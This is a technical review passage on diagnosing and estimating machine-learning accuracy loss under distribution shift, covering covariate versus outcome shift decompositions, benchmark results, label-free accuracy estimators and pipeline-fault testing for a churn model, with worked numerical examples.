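Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many domain generalisation benchmarks can't show whether specialised methods work. If a shortcut remains useful in the target data, a method that removes it has no advantage over a model that relies on it. The researchers derive conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on shortcuts, and show that source and target accuracy should then not have a strong positive linear correlation across models. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined do show that correlation.

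The large gains reported on the bird and face photos fit this argument, but researchers chose those datasets because they contain a known, strong shortcut. How much the specialised methods would help in practice depends on how often the shortcuts in the source data fail at real sites. The chest X-rays and tumour slides suggest that they fail at some hospitals.

Developers can plot each candidate model's accuracy on the source sites against its accuracy at a held-out site. If the two rise together, improving ordinary training is a reasonable choice, though the overall trend can hide groups of patients for whom it is reversed. If the points scatter or slope downwards, source accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model, and training methods that discourage shortcuts are worth testing at more held-out sites.

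## Finding out why a model loses accuracy in another US state

Testing a model at a held-out site shows how much accuracy it loses there, but the right fix depends on the cause. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied two models that lost similar amounts of accuracy for different reasons. One is a neural network, trained on data from Nebraska, that predicts from census survey answers whether a person has public health insurance. It was right for 84% of people in Nebraska and 66% in Louisiana. The other predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It was trained on the general patients of a safety-net hospital, which takes people whatever their ability to pay, and its accuracy was 70% for those patients and 53% for patients with heart failure.

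Most of the insurance model's loss of accuracy came from outcome shift, meaning that Nebraskans and Louisianans with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having public insurance. The readmission model's loss of accuracy came mainly from covariate shift, because heart failure patients more often had characteristics for which the model was already inaccurate.

### Splitting the loss in two

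The calculation behind such a diagnosis compares the model's error rate for the same kind of case in both places. Write R_S(x) for the share of source cases with inputs x that the model gets wrong, R_T(x) for the same share in the target, and E_S and E_T for averages over the source and target inputs. The loss is E_T[R_T] − E_S[R_S]. Now imagine a population with the target's mix of inputs, in which the model's error rate for each input is still the source's. Its overall error would be E_T[R_S]. Adding and subtracting this quantity splits the loss in two:

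E_T[R_T] − E_S[R_S] = (E_T[R_S] − E_S[R_S]) + E_T[R_T − R_S].

The part in round brackets is the effect of covariate shift, since only the mix of inputs changes. The rest is the effect of outcome shift. The model gives the same prediction for the same inputs in every state, so its error rate on them can change only if the outcomes change.

Suppose a company's model has one input, whether a customer is established or new, and is wrong about 10% of established customers and 30% of new ones. In the source, 80% of customers are established, so the overall error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. In the target, half are established, and the model is wrong about 10% of them and 40% of the new ones, so the error is 25%. With the target's mix and the source's error rates, the error would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. The change in mix therefore accounts for 6 of the 11 points of added error, and the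 change in new customers' outcomes accounts for the other 5.

Changing the outcomes before the mix gives a different answer. With the source's mix and the target's error rates, the error would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, so the outcomes account for 2 points and the mix for 9. The order matters because the 10-point rise in the error rate for new customers adds more to the overall error when they make up half the customers than when they make up a fifth.

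### Comparing only the cases that both places have

The two-part formula works only if the source contains every kind of input found in the target. If the target also had business customers and the source had none, nobody could measure the model's source error rate for them, and E_T[R_S] would be undefined. With 34 variables, as in the insurance data, some Louisianans may have no close match in Nebraska.

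Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare error rates on a shared distribution, which gives weight only to inputs found in both places. If s(x) and t(x) are the frequencies of an input in the source and target, the weight they recommend is

c(x) ∝ s(x) t(x) / [s(x) + t(x)],

scaled so that the weights add up to 1. It is large for inputs that are common in both places and zero for inputs that either place lacks. Writing E_C for an average over this distribution, the loss has three terms:

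E_T[R_T] − E_S[R_S] = (E_C[R_S] − E_S[R_S]) + E_C[R_T − R_S] + (E_T[R_T] − E_C[R_T]).

The first term is large if the shared inputs are harder for the model than the source's usual ones. The middle term is the outcome shift among shared inputs. The last term is the extra error on inputs more typical of the target, including any the source lacks. Cai and colleagues count the first and last terms as covariate shift.

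For the company, the weights before scaling are 0.8 × 0.5/1.3 = 0.308 for established customers and 0.2 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.143 for new ones, so new customers make up 31.7% of the shared distribution. The model's error on the shared distribution is 16.3% with the source's error rates and 19.5% with the target's. The three terms are 2.3, 3.2 and 5.5 points.

| Population used for the comparison | Share of new customers | Covariate shift (points) | Outcome shift (points) |
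|---|---|---|---|
| Target mix | 50% | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Source mix | 20% | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Shared, recommended weights | 31.7% | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Shared, smaller of the two frequencies | 28.6% | 8.1 | 2.9 |

The last row uses another definition that Cai and colleagues consider, which weights each input by the smaller of its two frequencies. They found that their conclusions didn't depend much on which shared distribution they used, and the last two rows are consistent with that. Switching from the target's mix to a shared distribution matters more, because it cuts the share of the loss attributed to outcome shift from 45% to 29%. The 1.8 points removed from that share move to the last term of the formula, which uses the target's error rates. A claim that outcome shift caused a certain share of a loss therefore means little unless it states the population used for the comparison. Where every target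 input also occurs in the source, the target's mix seems the most useful choice, because it gives the error that the company would avoid if the outcomes hadn't changed.

To estimate the shared distribution, analysts train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. They weight each source case by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target case by the probability that it came from the source, after correcting for unequal sample sizes. Analysts can train the classifier on inputs alone, but they need outcomes from the target to measure error rates there. Cai and colleagues designed the method for teams with enough target outcomes to evaluate a model but too few to train a new one.

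### Tracing the loss to single variables

A team that finds outcome shift still doesn't know which variable to examine. Many teams compare each variable's average in the two populations, but for the readmission model this check flagged nearly every variable. A variable can also change a lot without affecting accuracy, for example if the model barely uses it.

Feng and colleagues instead measure how well a shift in a few variables alone would reproduce the observed changes in error. For outcome shift, they start from each person's risk according to the source data, then use the target data to correct it for demographics and the chosen variables, such as income. This gives a predicted change in the model's error for each kind of person. The score for the chosen variables is

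1 − (mean squared gap between predicted and actual changes) / (mean squared actual change).

A score of 1 means that correcting for these variables fully reproduces the changes. The gain from adding income depends on which variables are already in the set, so the researchers average it over the possible sets of other variables. This average is called a Shapley value. For covariate shift, they change the distribution of the chosen variables and keep the way the other variables depend on them the same as in the source.

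In Louisiana, annual income contributed far more to the outcome shift than any other variable. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may explain this. Differences between the states' income limits for public insurance could also explain it.

Among the heart failure patients, two diagnoses contributed most to the covariate shift: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. Most other variables contributed little or nothing. The result made sense to the hospital's clinicians, because over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. Even with 3,750 patients in each group, the confidence intervals were too wide to show which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

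The researchers also tested the method in simulations. In one, the coefficient of one variable fell from 2 to 0.8 and another variable's fell from 0.4 to −0.4. A regression comparison ranked the first variable highest because its coefficient had changed more, while the new method ranked the second highest. To compare the rankings, the researchers revised the model using only the top one, two or three variables from each method. The new method's choices gave the most accurate revisions. On the Louisiana data, its advantage was less consistent, and some of its revisions were only as good as those based on a simpler ranking from a random forest.

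### Finding the people who lose most

A small average loss of accuracy can hide a large loss in part of the population. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes SHIFT, a method that looks for such subgroups in two stages. The user sets a minimum subgroup size and a maximum tolerable loss. In the first stage, SHIFT tests whether covariate shift has pushed any subgroup's loss above that maximum, then does the same for outcome shift. It uses one part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and another to test it.

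If the test finds such a subgroup, the second stage tests whether a shift in one variable, or a small set of variables, could explain the loss. SHIFT flags every set that this second test fails to rule out. With little data, the test rules out few sets, so a flagged variable is only a possible cause that someone still has to investigate.

In simulations where only one subgroup had changed, SHIFT detected the outcome shift in 56% of runs and the covariate shift in 94%. The better of two standard tests detected them in 26% and 46%.

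Singh and colleagues also repeated the comparison of Nebraska with Louisiana, using 12,000 people from Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average, and both covariate and outcome shift had harmed subgroups. The outcome test found a subgroup, about half of the Louisiana data, in which accuracy fell by 19.4%. The researchers sorted the variables into five categories, and the second stage identified demographics as a possible explanation for both shifts. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding about income, because Feng and colleagues had treated sex, age and race as a baseline and ranked only the other 31 variables, so demographics could not have come first.

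The researchers then compared two repairs. Retraining the model for everyone on all variables raised its AUROC in Louisiana from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, and only with respect to demographics, raised it to 0.748. The confidence intervals overlap, and within the affected subgroup the two repairs did about equally well (0.673 and 0.677). The largest difference was in a subgroup that full retraining had harmed, where the AUROC was 0.418 after full retraining and 0.664 after the targeted update. Both figures are very imprecise, and choosing this subgroup because full retraining failed there biases the comparison towards the targeted update. The result is still a reason to check whether retraining has made a model worse for any subgroup.

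### Choosing a repair

Cai and colleagues tested repairs on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. They created each shift, so they knew the correct diagnosis.

| Main source of the loss | Repair | Accuracy in the target |
|---|---|---|
| More of the difficult cases that the source already contains | Reweight the source cases and retrain | 69% to 80% |
| Cases that the source lacks | Collect such cases and retrain | 66% to 73% |
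| Different outcomes for the same inputs | Add a missing variable and retrain on the source | 61% to 70% |

In the reweighting test, the training data overrepresented people aged 25 or under. Giving older people more weight made the data resemble the general population. In the test with new cases, the training data contained nobody over 25, so no weighting could have supplied outcomes for people over that age.

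In the test with a new variable, the researchers trained a model in West Virginia without information on education and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Leaving out a variable can produce an outcome shift. Suppose that in both states 80% of graduates and 60% of other people of a given age have jobs. If a quarter of that age group are graduates in one state and half in the other, the employment rates are 65% and 70%. When the model's inputs don't include education, people with identical inputs have different employment rates in the two states. Once education is an input, the same difference becomes a covariate shift. Whether a loss counts as outcome shift therefore depends partly on which variables were recorded.

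On real data, the team has to guess which variable is missing. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a model trained in California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its accuracy fell by 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, mainly because of outcome shift. To locate the shift, they fitted a separate model to each place's outcomes, weighting the data towards the shared distribution. They then used a shallow decision tree to find where the two models disagreed most, which was on college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. Since such jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, the researchers added a census variable for English proficiency. This reduced the drop in accuracy to 2.1 points. Adding the same variable brought no significant improvement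 in South Dakota.

When no extra variable helps, the team needs outcome data from the target population. If all risks have shifted in a similar way, a modest number of outcomes may be enough to recalibrate the model. Otherwise, the model has to learn the new relation between the variables and the outcome. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that 250 labelled people from the group where the models disagreed improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than 250 chosen at random. A small target sample also helped them choose between versions of a model.

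Sometimes the solution is to correct the data rather than the model. Singh and colleagues moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital and found that covariate shift had reduced accuracy by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 42% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits as a leading explanation for both covariate and outcome shift, which can happen when a variable's meaning changes. The two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the discrepancy, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup.

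A repair that reduces the accuracy lost to one kind of shift can also increase the loss from another. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite image model that had learned to represent old and new images alike, the alignment approach described earlier. Compared with an ordinary model, it lost less accuracy to differences in those representations but more to changes in how they related to the correct labels, and it did no better overall on the new images.

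### Which shift dominates in tables

The income model comes from WhyShift, a benchmark that Liu, Wang and colleagues built from five datasets on the US population, taxi rides and road accidents. They trained 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations and split each drop in accuracy using Cai and colleagues' shared distribution. The last column gives the share of variation in target accuracy across configurations that a linear fit on source accuracy explains.

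| Task and shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Part due to outcome shift | Fit of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Taxi ride length, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
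| Public insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income, younger to older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

Source accuracy predicted target accuracy poorly where outcome shift dominated and much better where covariate shift did. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that outcome shift is rarer in image data because people label an image by looking at it, and the image usually contains the information they need. By contrast, a table with nine facts about a person leaves out much of what determines their income.

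In 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, outcome shift was usually the main cause, meaning it accounted for more than half of the loss. The paper's introduction says this was true of 80% of the pairs, but its results section says 87.2%. Outcome shift accounted for more than 60% of the loss in 70.2% of the pairs. Using the results section's figure, that leaves about one pair in six where it accounted for between 50% and 60%, and in those pairs a different comparison population could change which shift counts as the main cause. Many of the pairs also share a dataset and a source state, so they provide less evidence than 169 independent cases would.

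How common outcome shift appears also depends on which comparisons researchers choose. Liu, Wang and colleagues looked at five popular tests that train a model on the largest demographic group and apply it to the smallest. The model's error in the smallest group was only slightly higher than that of the best model for that group, so the relation between the inputs and the outcome had mostly carried over.

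*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) covers a wider range of subjects but has less detail on causes. For each of the benchmark's 15 tasks, the researchers tuned gradient-boosted tree models, chose the one that did best on validation data, and measured how much accuracy it lost between source and target data. The losses ranged from 1 to 34 points. The loss was 2.6 points for predicting who votes in another region, 5.9 for readmission among patients from another admission source, and 22.6 for repayment of home equity loans in another risk band. Models designed for robustness sometimes narrowed the gap but lost source accuracy in doing so, and none consistently beat ordinary models.

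Gardner and colleagues found that target accuracy rose roughly in line with source accuracy (a correlation of 0.81), which seems to conflict with WhyShift. But they pooled all 15 tasks, and pooling can create a trend when some tasks are easier than others in both domains. WhyShift plots each pair of places separately, which is closer to what a developer faces when choosing a model for one task.

Gardner and colleagues also found that larger losses in accuracy went with larger changes in how common the outcome was. Together with source accuracy, this change explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. But it can't be used to tell whether covariate shift or outcome shift dominates. Public insurance can be more common in another state because more people there are poor (covariate shift) or because people with the same income are more likely to qualify (outcome shift). Gardner and colleagues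 did not try to separate the two and expect nearly every real case to mix them.

Later work supports WhyShift's main finding only in part. Feng and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Nebraska and Louisiana using a different model and the target mix as the comparison population, but Singh and colleagues found harm from both shifts. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) addresses the same problem, that source data may contain little information about the target. It uses language models to add background information about a place, which can partly make up for missing variables. WhyShift contains no medical data, and its developers say that medicine may show other patterns. For example, the loss among heart failure patients came mainly from covariate shift.

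## Estimating a churn model's accuracy before the outcomes are known

Diagnosing a loss of accuracy by comparing a model's errors in two populations requires recent outcomes, which a company predicting churn (whether customers will leave) doesn't have. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses data from KKBOX, a music streaming service. Its model scores each subscription seven days before it expires, and a customer counts as having churned if they fail to renew within 30 days of expiry. The company has to wait 37 days to find out whether a prediction was right, and a lender may wait months or years. Until then, the company has only the new customers' records, the model's predictions and a set of older customers whose outcomes it knows. From these it has to judge how well the model is working and which faults in the data are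 worth repairing.

### Monitoring the inputs

Companies often monitor the inputs instead. A two-sample test calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the old and new records came from the same distribution. If this probability, the p-value, falls below a chosen level, the software raises an alarm. For a numerical input such as weekly listening time, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shares of old and new customers below each value and uses the largest difference.

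Some alarms are due to chance. In the churn case, Leest and colleagues test five parts of the data pipeline each week using Fisher's exact test, which checks for differences in proportions, at a significance level of 0.1. Even if nothing had changed, up to 41% of weeks would have at least one alarm, assuming the tests were independent.

Other alarms respond to real differences that are too small to matter, because a test can detect even tiny differences with enough data. With 100,000 customers in each sample, a rise in the share of new customers from 50% to 50.5% has a p-value of about 0.025. With only 100 in each, a much larger rise, from 20% to 30%, has a p-value of about 0.10, so a test at the usual 5% level would miss it.

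The population stability index (PSI) measures the size of a change and does not grow with the number of records. The analyst divides an input into groups and compares each group's share of the source, s_i, with its share of the target, t_i:

PSI = Σ (t_i − s_i) × ln(t_i / s_i).

If established customers fall from 80% to 50% and new ones rise from 20% to 50%, the index is (−0.3) × ln(0.625) + 0.3 × ln(2.5), or about 0.42. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a major shift. But if the model is wrong about 15% of customers in both groups, its error rate stays at 15%. The index can also be zero while the model fails, if the mix stays the same but customers in each group start behaving differently. Leest and colleagues note that engineers rely on such measures even though the measures correlate only weakly with actual performance loss.

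### Reweighting customers whose outcomes are known

Importance weighting estimates the model's error on the target data by weighting labelled customers from the source data to account for the change in inputs. Each labelled customer with inputs x gets the weight w(x) = t(x)/s(x), where t(x) and s(x) are the frequencies of x in the target and source data. The estimated error is the weighted share of labelled customers that the model gets wrong.

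With the same change of mix, established customers get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and new ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. For the company in the earlier two-group example, whose model was wrong about 10% of established customers and 30% of new ones in the source, the estimate is

0.8 × 0.625 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 20%.

The estimated error of 20% would be correct under covariate shift. But that company's new customers had also become harder to predict, and the true error was 25%. The estimate doesn't reflect this change because it uses only the old outcomes.

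Large weights also make the estimate imprecise. A group that grows from 1% to 50% of customers gets a weight of 50, so among 1,000 labelled customers, ten people determine half of the estimate. The usual measure of effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is then about 40. With many inputs, analysts usually estimate the weights with a source-versus-target classifier, as they do for the shared distribution, and the classifier's errors add to the error in the accuracy estimate.

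*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) reweights the source records without estimating the full ratio of frequencies. The method, EPA, divides each input and the model's predictions into ten bins, then finds weights that make the share of source records in each bin match the share in the target data. Of the many sets of weights that would do this, EPA chooses the one closest to equal weights, which limits how much any one record can count.

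The tests of EPA used census data and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's error was the average gap between its predicted probability and the actual outcome. For moves between states and years that raised this error by 24 to 34 points, EPA's estimates were off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 16.7 for estimates based on a classifier's weights. These moves were all harmful, so they can't show how often EPA gives false alarms. Among 292 artificial shifts, some harmful and some not, EPA detected 76.5% of the harmful ones and gave false alarms for 5.6% of the rest. The classifier's weights detected about as many harmful shifts (75.7%) but gave false alarms for 17.1% of the rest.

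EPA still requires that some model exist that would be accurate in both the source and target domains, which is the λ condition from the bound on target error. Amoukou and colleagues say that if no such model exists, neither EPA nor any other reweighting method can be expected to work.

### A real change in customers or a broken pipeline

Importance weighting also assumes that the records mean the same thing as before. A model's inputs come from a data pipeline, the software that collects events, joins tables and calculates each customer's features. Leest and colleagues describe two reasons recorded listening could fall. Customers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or an identifier may stop matching between two tables, so the pipeline can't find some customers' listening events and enters zero, even though those customers are as active as before and no more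 likely to leave.

If a change in customers and a failed join produce the same recorded values, no test on those values alone can distinguish them. The company should retrain or recalibrate the model if customers have changed, but repair the join if it has failed.

The researchers simulated each case and tried two estimators. Importance weighting treats the fall in recorded activity as real. The other estimator, based on optimal transport, treats it as a change in the records only. It pairs each new record with a labelled old one, keeping the total distance between paired records small, and assumes that the old record's outcome still applies. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of churners found.

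| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failed for half the customers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption about the cause was right. When both changes happened together, the company would have done better to assume that F1 hadn't changed, perhaps because the two effects partly cancelled out.

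### Reproducing both changes on labelled data

Leest and colleagues propose checking the pipeline's logs for evidence of faults, such as a failed join, and then reproducing those faults in the records of earlier customers whose outcomes are known. In their example, age is missing for 60% of current customers, and the pipeline records it as 33. They therefore change the age of three of five earlier customers to 33. They then weight all five so that their countries and listening activity resemble those of current customers. They leave age out of the weighting because a recorded age of 33 no longer means that the customer is 33. The two customers who churned get weights of 1.35 and 1.65, which raises the group's churn rate from 40% to 60%. Finally, they run the model on the altered records and use the weights to calculate its performance.

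Other faults need different records:

| Fault | What the company has to record | How to reproduce it on old customers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field or failed join | Whether the value or the match was missing | Remove values at the current rate and fill them in as the pipeline does |
| Activity summary not updated | Age of the summary | Substitute an older stored summary |
| Delay in processing events | Length of the delay | Drop the most recent events and recalculate |
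| Changed conversion or software version | Original values and version number | Convert the old customers' original values in the new way |

To estimate the gain from a repair, the researchers run the test twice. The first run uses the current mix of customers and all the current faults. The second uses the same mix but leaves out the fault to be repaired. The difference in performance is the estimated gain.

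They tested the method by adding known faults to real datasets in which the population had also changed. For churn, the accuracy estimates had these average errors, in percentage points:

| Estimate | Missing data | Outdated activity summary | Changed calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 13.45 | 12.58 | 13.51 |
| Ordinary importance weighting | 4.87 | 4.96 | 3.90 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 12.32 | 12.66 | 13.18 |
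| Reweight on unaffected data only | 4.50 | 4.12 | 3.70 |
| Do both | 2.95 | 3.82 | 3.27 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the reweighting, and reproducing the fault as well reduced the error by only a further 0.3 to 1.6 points. Reproducing the fault mattered much more for a model of trip durations, where it accounted for most of the improvement under missing data. Churn F1 was harder to estimate than accuracy, with errors of 7 to 8 points even with both steps. For a loan default model with missing data, assuming no change gave a better estimate of F1 than the full method.

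The estimates of repair gain support the method more consistently. Reweighting the data to match the current customers reduced the error for every dataset, type of fault and measure. For churn F1 with missing data, the average error fell from 2.36 to 1.55 points.

The researchers then followed the churn model through twelve weeks with five added faults. In week 6, the join to the customer profile table failed for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a changed payment mapping would have helped most, and the method identified this repair. In week 9, the most useful repair was correcting a change in monetary units. The method identified this too but underestimated the gain, and the version without reweighting estimated a slight loss. In week 12, updating an outdated activity summary would have lowered F1 because the model would have missed more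 churners.

The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall occurred even without the added faults, so they hadn't caused it. The churn rate nearly doubled at the same time, and reweighting on the recorded inputs did not reproduce the fall. Customers with the same records may have become more likely to leave, although Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause.

These tests were also easier than real use, because in most of them the researchers specified which faults were present. When they added four faults at once and specified only some of them, the estimates improved with each one specified. They have not yet tried the method on a live system, where someone would have to set up logging for each fault in advance.

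### Using the model's confidence

Many other estimators use the confidence of the model's predictions. A churn model that gives a customer a 10% chance of leaving predicts with 90% confidence that the customer will stay. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence over all new customers. It is correct if the model is well calibrated on them.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), needs only a cut-off:

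1. Measure the model's error on labelled source data that took no part in training.
2. Find the confidence threshold at which the share of those labelled cases below it equals the error.
3. Report the share of new cases below the same threshold as the estimated error.

For example, a model is wrong about two of ten labelled customers, and its confidences for the ten are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55. Two predictions fall below a threshold of 0.65, which matches the number of errors, though they don't have to be the two wrong predictions. For ten new customers, the confidences are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.64, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.53. Four are below 0.65, so ATC estimates an error rate of 40%.

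Average confidence gives a much lower error estimate for the same customers, 24%, because their mean confidence is 76%. A third method, difference of confidences, adds the fall in mean confidence (from 82.4% to 76%) to the known error of 20%, which gives 26.4%. The new customers' data can't show which estimate is right. ATC works if the threshold separates the same share of mistakes in the new data as in the old. Average confidence needs the confidences to be accurate, while difference of confidences needs the change in them to be accurate.

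In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained eight radar detectors on recordings of ships and buoys and tested each on 70 recordings from other hours, when the sea reflected the signal differently. The detectors often remained confident when they were wrong, so average confidence and ATC greatly underestimated high error rates.

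Zang and colleagues' alternative uses the class proportions in the source data. Suppose 20% of past customers churned, but the model gives each of ten new customers a 5% chance of leaving. Average confidence implies an error of 5%. Zang and colleagues instead assume that two of the ten will leave, matching the past rate. Their method assigns "leaves" to the two customers with the highest predicted chances (here any two, since all ten are tied) and "stays" to the rest, then averages the gaps between the predicted chances and the assigned outcomes. This gives (2 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.05)/10, or 23%. If two customers do leave, the true error is 20%, since the model predicted that everyone would stay. A second version calculates the share of gaps above a threshold, which is set on labelled data much as in ATC.

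The method depends on the class proportions staying the same. Zang and colleagues consider this reasonable for their radar scenes, but the churn rate nearly doubled in week 8 of the KKBOX case. If four of the ten customers leave, the true error is 40%, but the estimate is still 23%.

In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present FRAP, which combines the tested model's predictions with those of a general image model, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It then measures how well the tested model agrees with the combination and applies a threshold as ATC does. The table gives average errors in percentage points. The radar figures give equal weight to low and high ranges of the true error rate, so they are not directly comparable with the image figures.

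| Estimator | 18 image test sets | Radar, target or no target |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.30 | 32.17 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.70 | 31.45 |
| Importance weighting by confidence | 13.76 | 31.97 |
| ATC | 8.45 | 27.09 |
| Best new method in each study | 6.53 (FRAP) | 2.17 (thresholded class matching) |

FRAP's average error is the lowest in its study, but an earlier method that also matches predictions to the source's class proportions came close, at 6.72. FRAP had the smallest error on only 6 of the 18 image test sets. On handwritten digits its error was 12.4 points, against 2.0 for average confidence. Replacing the general image model with random predictions raised FRAP's average error only to 8.10, still slightly below ATC's, so the general model's knowledge explains only part of the result. It's also unclear what general model could play this role for a table of customer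 records.

Because churners are usually a minority, a model can be overconfident about customers it predicts will stay and underconfident about those it predicts will leave, and a single threshold can't correct both. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each predicted class, which reduced ATC's average error from 4.38 to 3.50 points over three image classification tasks with 197 shifts. Adapting other confidence methods in the same way reduced their error from 21 to 14 points for F1 and from 31 to 27 for precision. If a company offers a discount to every customer flagged as likely to leave, the share of that money it wastes depends on the model's precision, which could remain very uncertain even when the estimate of accuracy is good.

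### Two worlds with the same records

All of these methods depend on an assumption about what has stayed the same, and no algorithm can avoid making one. Suppose a company scores 1,000 customers and flags 200 of them as likely to leave. The model's accuracy is 100% if exactly those 200 leave, and zero if they stay and the other 800 leave. The old labelled data, the new records and the predictions are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only these would give the same estimate for both.

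Suppose a churn model's predictions are all correct in one scenario and all wrong in another, but the data available before the outcomes are known are the same in both. An estimator of the model's accuracy must then return the same number in both. An estimate of 90% would be off by 10 points in the first scenario and 90 points in the second. An estimate of 50% minimizes the largest possible error, but it is still off by 50 points either way. More unlabelled customers wouldn't help, because their data could also be the same in both scenarios.

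The same problem arises in milder cases. In the importance weighting example, the old outcomes and the new records are the same whether the true error is 20% or 25%, so any single estimate must be off by at least 2.5 points in one of the two cases. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) also calls the task impossible without an assumption about the shift, and Zang and colleagues accept this limit for estimates from a detector's outputs.

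Assumptions limit which changes the estimate must account for. Importance weighting assumes that customers with the same records behave as they did before, and class matching assumes that the churn rate has not changed. Judging whether either assumption is justified requires knowledge of the business or actual outcomes. A streaming service that has just raised its prices, for example, has good reason to doubt both.

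Once the outcomes for a week arrive, the company can at least compare the model's actual accuracy with what each method estimated at the time. This would reveal a method that is regularly too optimistic, but it wouldn't guarantee a warning of the next sudden change.

### The value of a few fresh labels

A random sample of current cases with known outcomes can be used to estimate the model's accuracy without any assumption about the shift. If the true error is 20%, a sample of 100 will usually give an estimate within 8 points of it, and a sample of 400 within 4. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) reports similar precision on a collection of photos in 100 categories, where accuracy estimates from randomly chosen labels were typically off by 9.8 points with 20 labels and 5.0 with 80.

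When a model's error rate is between 20% and 50%, labelling about 25 to 40 random images would estimate it about as accurately as FRAP, whose estimates are off by 6.5 points on average. If an expert needs five minutes per image, 40 labels take less than half a day. For most image models, labelling a small sample seems better than relying on any label-free estimator alone, though these estimators are useful for checks that run every hour or at hundreds of sites.

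Labels can also help repair the model. Amoukou and colleagues tested this on census shifts that raised the error by 14 to 24 points. Updating the model on reweighted source data improved performance by 13.9%, while using labelled target data improved it by 27.4%.

The company can't buy churn labels for current customers because the outcomes don't exist yet. Using only the outcomes that arrive early would bias the estimate. A renewal is known as soon as the customer pays, but a customer counts as lost only 30 days after expiry, so the early outcomes all come from people who stayed. The estimates of the churn model's accuracy are off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. If the model misclassifies 10% to 20% of customers, that is about as precise as an estimate from 40 to 120 random labels. Having that information 37 days sooner could be very useful, provided that customers with the same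 records still behave as they did before.

The company can check for pipeline faults without waiting for the outcomes. It could pick 100 current customers at random and compare the features the model received with the original events and payments. Even a join that fails for only 3% of customers would show up in about 95% of such samples.

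## Keeping a guaranteed error rate when customer queries change

Churn predictions can't be checked for weeks, but staff can read a customer query the same day and label it with what the customer wanted. The company can use a sample of these labelled queries both to estimate the system's accuracy and to put an upper limit on its error rate, with a stated level of confidence.

Systems that answer customer queries often use a selective model, which gives each prediction a confidence score, answers if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the query to a person. Its coverage is the share of queries it answers, and its precision is the share of those answers that are correct. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers coverage.

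Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied guarantees for selective models in *Available Guardrails*, partly on a collection of queries called CLINC150. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced CLINC150 in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* to test systems that sort queries by intent, meaning what the customer wants, such as paying a bill. It covers 150 intents in ten domains and includes out-of-scope queries, which match none of the 150. The classifiers that Larson and colleagues tested did well on the supported intents but struggled to identify the out-of-scope queries.

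### Certifying precision with labelled answers

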